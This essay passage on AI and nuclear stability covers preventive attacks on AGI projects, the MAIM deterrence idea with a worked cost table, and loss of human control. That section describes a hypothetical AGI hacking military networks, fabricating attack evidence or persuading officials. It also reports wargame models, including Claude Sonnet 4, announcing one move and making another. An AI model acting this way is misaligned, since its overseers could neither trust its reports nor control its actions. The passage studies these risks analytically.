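A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to attack while it still can. Strategists call this preventive war. It counts as deliberate rather than preemptive war because the attacker doesn't think the rival is about to strike.

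Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of attacks on AI projects to keep the peace. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that made a dangerous bid for superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks and finally by bombing the data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to make such a bid.

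The three authors deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, and that careful management could discourage dangerous projects without causing escalation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence itself risks military escalation. It would be especially unstable if developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left.

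A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose the rival's project has a chance q of succeeding and giving the rival a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 100. An attack has a chance s of stopping the project and causes a loss of A, including any retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting when s × q × 100 is greater than A.

| Attack | Cost (A) | Chance of stopping the project (s) | Looks better than waiting if q exceeds |
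|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a poorly protected project | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| Cyberattack on a well-protected project | 2 | 1% | Never |
| Missile strike on either | 30 | 60% | 50% |

A government that puts q at 20 percent would sabotage a poorly protected project but leave a well-protected one alone. A government that puts q at 60 percent would still choose sabotage against the poorly protected project, but would see only missiles as worthwhile against the well-protected one. Protecting a project therefore makes an attack less likely, but much more dangerous if it happens.

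The attacker would also have to estimate q from outside, and a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that serves office software. This is the security dilemma again, but with a deadline, because a government may believe it has only months left to act. Even if it destroys the buildings, copies of the AI may survive elsewhere.

Preventive attacks on weapons programmes have some precedent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which could both retaliate with nuclear weapons against a strike on their territory. This is a strong reason to expect restraint, and a reason to doubt that the threat behind MAIM is credible at its highest level.

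### Loss of human control

People could also lose control of an AGI. If it pursued aims its owners had not intended, it might break into military networks, fabricate evidence of an attack or persuade officials to do something they would otherwise refuse to do. Requiring a human to approve every launch would not prevent any of these actions.

Payne's models sometimes announced one move and made another. Claude Sonnet 4's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. This shows that an LLM can produce a deceptive strategy. But the game required a public signal and a separate private action, and its rules let the two differ, so this is weak evidence that a model would deceive the officials it works for.

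Loss of control could cause a war even if the AI had no access to nuclear weapons. If a government's system attacked foreign networks, the victims might not believe the government when it said it had not ordered the attack. But every government would have an interest in stopping such a system, which might make it easier to agree in advance on how to report an accident and ask for help.

### Is planning for AGI a distraction?

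Horowitz and Kahn think American policy pays too much attention to AGI. According to AllMind AI's summary of their 2025 essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, they argue that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon. They want the United States to focus on spreading existing AI quickly through government and industry, as China does. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* mentions a newspaper article in which Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Selina Xu also argue against obsessing over AGI.

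The objection is strong in nuclear policy. Armed forces are already choosing software for intelligence analysis and planning, and experts who spend a year on superintelligence are not spending that year testing this software. Claims about AGI are also hard to check, whereas an evaluator can measure within a month or so how often an LLM misreports a missile's readiness. However, armed forces that adopt AI rapidly may rely on it before they understand it, as discussed earlier. A government that followed the essay's general advice would need to make an exception for nuclear forces.

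Supporters of planning for AGI can reply that some preparations take a long time. A missile submarine ordered today may still be on patrol in the 2060s, so its designers have to consider much better AI than exists now. Leaders may also act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not the sceptics are right. If leaders in Washington or Beijing come to expect AGI within a few years, as most of the practitioners in the September 2026 survey did, they could be tempted to attack a rival's project well before anyone knows whether AGI is possible.

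The reply supports maintaining forces that can survive a surprise and holding talks about attacks on data centres, because both would be useful even if AGI never came. It gives much less support to delaying tests of today's software, or to rushing an AI project for fear that a rival is about to win.
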